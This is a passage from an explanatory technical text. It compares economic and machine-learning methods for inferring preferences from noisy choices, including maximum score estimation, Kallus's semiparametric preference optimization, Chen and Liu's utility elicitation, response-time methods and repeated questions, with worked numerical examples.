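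The sizes of the two kinds of error are hard to compare because economists report changes in a coefficient, while AI researchers usually report regret or log loss. One way to compare them is by how much the person loses from a mistake. Apesteguia and Ballester's two models gave average risk-aversion coefficients of 0.66 and 0.75 for the same Danish adults. If 0.75 is correct and an adviser uses 0.66, the adviser will think that a 10% chance of $60, with $1 otherwise, is worth $2.17 to the person, when it is worth $1.93. The adviser makes the wrong choice only if the alternative is a sure amount between these figures, and the person then loses at most about 25 cents. By contrast, a robot that mistakes short-sightedness for indifference to the far prize gives up a prize worth 4 for one worth 1.

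Some errors in risk estimation are more serious. In Drichoutis and Lusk's estimates under rank-dependent utility, the same people looked risk averse or risk seeking depending on the error specification. Under that theory, cautious choices can be explained by the shape of the utility function or by the weights people give to probabilities, much as a robot can explain a driver's choice of the slow road by the driver's values or by their mistakes.

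## Inferring values without fixing the error distribution

The logit model makes one assumption about values and another about errors, and a mistake in either can distort what the analyst infers. Several methods weaken one of these assumptions.

| Method | Assumption about values | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | A formula with a few unknowns | Gumbel shocks of one size |
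| Maximum score | A formula with a few unknowns | The better option wins more than half the time |
| Semiparametric preference optimization | Any reward a language model can represent | Any curve from reward gap to probability, but the same one for every pair |
| Utility elicitation by Chen and Liu | Any rising utility curve that never gets steeper | Gumbel shocks of one size |

### Counting correct predictions

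Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator in 1975. The analyst tries out different values and keeps those that predict the most choices correctly.

Suppose a commuter can pay extra for faster trains. They pay when each minute saved costs 10p, 20p or 40p, and decline when it costs 30p, 50p or 60p.

| Value of a minute | Answers predicted correctly, out of six |
|---|---|
| Under 10p | 3 |
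| 10p to 20p | 4 |
| 20p to 30p | 5 |
| 30p to 40p | 4 |
| 40p to 50p | 5 |
| 50p to 60p | 4 |
| Over 60p | 3 |

Two ranges tie, which is common with few choices because the score changes in whole steps. Asking again at 30p and 40p would break the tie. At either price, the commuter will decline more than half the time if a minute is worth 25p to them, and will usually pay if it is worth 45p.

The analyst isn't misled if the commuter answers some questions carefully and others carelessly. In Xing's example of three answers that raters judge with unequal precision, the true ranking agrees with about 208 of 300 votes, while the incorrect ranking produced by the Bradley–Terry model agrees with 188. The method also avoids the turning point in the economics of risk because it ignores the size of the utility gap. If the person's tastes change between choices, as in the random preference model, the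 method estimates the median taste.

Without an assumed error distribution, the analyst can't learn how often the person errs. Halving the estimation error also takes about eight times as many choices, compared with four times for the logit model. Joel Horowitz's 1992 version, which smooths the estimator's step function, needs fewer than eight times as many if the error distribution is smooth enough. The questions also have to involve trade-offs. If raters only see pairs that differ in length or in accuracy, but never both, the analyst learns that they like each but not how much of one makes up for the other.

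Reward models are too flexible for this method. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that any two reward functions that rank every pair of answers the same way get the same score. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three answers fit as well as 100, 1 and 0, but only the second set makes a coin toss between the best and worst answers far better than the middle one. The method fails altogether when most people choose the worse option, for example because they miss a hidden error.

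### Learning the curve

Kallus keeps the assumption that votes depend on the reward gap but lets the data determine the curve that turns gaps into probabilities. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because one number, the index, carries everything about a pair that affects the vote. For a language model π and a reference model π₀, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference, the index is

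t = ln [π(first answer)/π₀(first answer)] − ln [π(second answer)/π₀(second answer)]

and the probability that a rater prefers the first answer is Ψ(t), where Ψ is an unknown rising curve. This is the gap from direct preference optimization without the multiplier β, which the unknown curve absorbs.

A curve that can take any shape might seem able to explain any votes, but gaps have to add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A beats C by 2. In his experiments, Kallus used the curve

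Ψ(t) = ½σ(4(t − s)) + ½σ(4(t + s))

where σ is the logistic curve. It describes votes in which half the raters add s to the first answer and half add s to the second. With s at 1.5, the better answer gets 56% of votes when the gap is 1 and 94% when it is 2. A logit model would fit gaps of 0.24 and 2.76 to those two pairs, so the second would look more than eleven times as large as the first. A single-index model can fit gaps of 1, 1 and 2, with a curve that passes through 56% and 94%. With enough different answers, such sums determine the gaps up to a common scale.

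Kallus offers three ways to train a language model without knowing the curve:

- For each candidate model, sort the comparisons by their index, fit the best rising step function to the votes, and keep the candidate with the highest likelihood.
- Estimate the curve by averaging the votes on pairs with a similar index, then use it in the usual loss.
- Compare pairs with other pairs, so that the index is higher where the first answer won than where it lost. This needs no estimate of the curve.

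The pairs-of-pairs approach uses the whole range of gaps, whereas maximum score uses only each gap's sign.

With enough data, the trained model is guaranteed to approach the one with the highest average reward among those within a chosen distance of the reference. The developer must choose this distance because votes don't reveal the scale of the reward. The proofs require that the best model is among the candidates, that the data cover the answers the reference would give, and that training finds the exact optimum. Kallus also proves how fast the error falls for the averaging method. If the curve is smooth enough, having to estimate it doesn't slow the decrease.

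In a simulation with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As s grew, direct preference optimization got worse, and the averaging method did best throughout. Kallus also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated votes for 5,000 prompts, with an existing reward model standing in for the true reward. Direct preference optimization again got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic. A pairs-of-pairs version was the most stable alternative, but there were only four runs. Neither experiment used human votes, so they don't show whether real raters depart from the logistic curve enough for the choice of method to matter.

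The method fails when precision differs between pairs. In the earlier example, raters judge length four times as precisely as accuracy, so a single curve gives length four times the weight, as the logit model would.

### A free utility curve

Chen and Liu instead keep Gumbel shocks with a single precision and let the utility of money be any increasing, concave function with a bounded slope. Concavity means the person is risk averse or risk neutral.

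The likelihood depends on utility only at the prizes in the questions. The estimator therefore finds precision times utility at each of those prizes and joins the points with straight lines. With these products as the unknowns, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, so standard software can find the best fit.

For example, suppose a person takes £50 for sure over an even chance of £100 on 59.9% of occasions, and over an 80% chance of £100 on 45.0%. The log odds are 0.4 and −0.2. With the utility of nothing set to 0,

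λu(50) − 0.5λu(100) = 0.4

λu(50) − 0.8λu(100) = −0.2

Subtracting gives λu(100) = 2, so λu(50) = 1.4. If the utility of £100 is 1, the precision λ is 2 and the utility of £50 is 0.7.

A question helps trace the curve only if its equation isn't a combination of the earlier ones. Offering a 25% chance of £50 or a 12.5% chance of £100 would only divide the first equation by four. Chen and Liu prove that, if the questions are varied enough, the error at the prizes scales as √(N/K), where N is the number of different prizes and K the number of questions. The straight lines between the prizes add an error proportional to 1/N. Adding prizes reduces the second error but increases the first. Constants aside, the two balance when N is the cube root of K, or about 10 prizes for 1,000 questions. Chen and Liu suggest working in rounds, asking questions about the current prizes that are as different as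 possible and then adding one new prize.

The bounds are useful for choosing questions but not for judging an estimate's accuracy. They grow exponentially with the highest precision the analyst allows. At the limit of 100 that Chen and Liu use in their simulations, the bounds contain a factor of about 10⁸⁷.

The simulations are hard to interpret because the simulated chooser is so noisy. Even with the largest possible gap between two options, it picks the better one only 52.5% of the time. With 200 prizes and 1,000 questions, the largest error in precision times utility averaged 0.15 for varied questions and 0.24 for redundant ones. But the true values only run from 0 to 0.1, so estimating zero for every prize would have given a largest error of just 0.1. The relative results are more informative. Errors fell faster when the estimator required the curve to rise and never get steeper, and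 they barely fell when the analyst fixed the size of the noise at a wrong value.

The method can't describe someone who is cautious over small prizes and bold over large ones, because their utility curve gets steeper over large prizes. If precision varies between questions, the estimates can stay wrong however many questions the person answers. Chen and Liu understate this problem when they write that wrong assumptions about the error may reduce efficiency.

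### Fast answers and slow answers

If the noise can take any form, choices alone reveal nothing about preferences. Someone who picks A 60% of the time might still prefer B on average, if they slightly favour A on most occasions and strongly favour B on the rest. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can rule this out, because people usually decide faster when they strongly favour one option.

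Their condition is that A must be ahead at every cut-off time. If p is the share of choices that go to A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of A and B choices that take no longer than t, then

p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t) for every t

The table shows two people who each answer the same question 100 times.

| Answers given within | First person: A / B | Second person: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 / 5 | 5 / 20 |
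| 2 seconds | 35 / 15 | 20 / 30 |
| 4 seconds | 50 / 30 | 45 / 38 |
| Any time | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

The first person prefers A. The second person's quick choices mostly went to B, so the analyst can't draw a conclusion.

To see why the condition works, write the average utility gap in favour of A as

∫ [Pr(gap > v) − Pr(gap < −v)] dv

over all positive v. If larger gaps always mean faster answers, the answers given before some cut-off are exactly those where the gap exceeded some size v in either direction. When A leads at every cut-off, the bracket is never negative, and neither is the average. The analyst needs to know only that speed rises with the size of the gap in the same way for both options. Data from a logit or probit model always meet the condition for the better option, as do data from any other model with symmetric noise, so with enough data an analyst who trusts the logit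 gets the same answer this way.

Which option has the higher average utility can depend on how utility is scaled, as an example in the 2018 draft by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer shows. A person chooses between 1 for sure and a 5% chance of 20. Their utility is money raised to a power drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 at each choice. They take the sure amount 60% of the time, yet the gamble's average utility is 0.05 higher. The draft presents this as a case where assuming symmetric noise misleads the analyst. But if we rescale each utility function so that the prize of 20 always has utility 1, the sure amount has the higher average, also by about 0.05, although every choice stays the same. Response times can help only if decision speed depends on the utility gap in one of these scales and not the other.

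If the noise is symmetric, response times also show which average gap is larger. Suppose a person picks C over A 80% of the time. The gap is then below zero 20% of the time, so by symmetry it is more than twice its average another 20% of the time. Those are the fastest answers, and they make up a quarter of the choices of C, so the 25th percentile of the response times for C corresponds to a gap of twice the average. If the person picks C over B 60% of the time, the corresponding percentile is the 67th (0.4/0.6). If the first time is 1.2 seconds and the second is 3 seconds, the average gap between C and A is larger than the one between C and B. We can then infer that the person prefers B to A, even if they have never compared the two.

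The method needs enough repeats of each question to show the spread of response times. The Zurich study of the common ratio effect asked each question eleven times. The method also assumes that quick answers reflect strong preferences, which may not hold for moral choices. Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues (2023), in *Please Take a Minute*, found that when people decided about benefits to others, their choices changed systematically over a minute of thought, and they came to care more about the total benefit. In such cases, people may soon revise a fast answer.

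### Response times in reward learning

Reward-learning researchers mostly use a more specific model of timing, the drift-diffusion model. Evidence wanders randomly while drifting towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap, and the person chooses when it reaches one of two boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* puts the boundaries at ½ and −½. The choice probabilities are then exactly those of a logit model with precision 1. Because the evidence drifts at a constant rate, its average position at the end equals the gap times the average time, and so

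gap = average final position / average response time

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.151 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.050 |

From choices alone, an analyst can tell a gap of 6 from a gap of 10 only from rare mistakes, which happen about once in 400 choices at 6 and once in 22,000 at 10. Average response times, by contrast, differ by 40%. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which studies systems that learn while choosing what to ask next, finds that response times add most when preferences are strong. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that with linear rewards, the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while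 the error of their method grows only polynomially. Their experiments on preferences between images support this result.

Response times can also help a system adapt to new people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that a model given only a new person's choices can't always adapt to their reward, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The method relies on several people with identical tastes answering each question, which would be hard to arrange.

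The formula underestimates gaps when response times include anything besides deciding. If reading and clicking add 0.05 units to every answer, a true gap of 10 is estimated as 5, while a gap of 1 is estimated as 0.82. The distortion is worst for strong preferences, where response times are supposed to help most. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on strength of preference, also discusses complications in the link between response speed and preference strength.

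Suppose a hasty rater's boundaries are half as far apart as usual, so they decide on less evidence. When the true gap is 1, they choose the better answer 62% of the time, and the ordinary logit model gives an estimated gap of 0.5. The response-time formula gives an estimate of 2, because it treats fast answers as evidence of strong preference. With many answers from this rater, an analyst can correct the error by estimating the boundaries from choices and response times together. If the random part of the evidence is equally large for everyone, this method separates carefulness from strength of preference, which is impossible with choices alone.

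### Asking the same question again

Asking the same person a question more than once measures how inconsistent their answers are without assuming a formula for the noise. Repeats are especially useful in reward modelling, where a split vote can come from people who disagree with each other or from people who are individually undecided.

Suppose 73.1% of raters prefer the first of two answers. If every rater has the same 73.1% chance of choosing it each time, their first and second votes will match 60.7% of the time. If each rater has a fixed opinion, the votes will always match. In between, the agreement rate shows how much of the variation comes from differences between people:

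variance between people = p(1 − p) − (1 − agreement rate)/2

Here p is the overall share, and each person's two votes are independent given their own tendencies. If a person's two votes agree 80% of the time, the result is 0.197 − 0.100 = 0.097, so about half of the variation in votes comes from disagreement between people. A developer could learn this by collecting two votes per rater, which would double the cost of labelling. Measuring one person's choice probability on one question takes far more votes. If that probability is near 73%, a standard error of 5 percentage points requires about 80 repeats.

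Each repeated question also takes the place of one that could have revealed something new about values. In Chen and Liu's theory, asking the same few questions repeatedly may leave a permanent error.

People who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. Others switch on purpose, as many of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects did. Repeating a question also doesn't reveal a mistake that a person makes every time.
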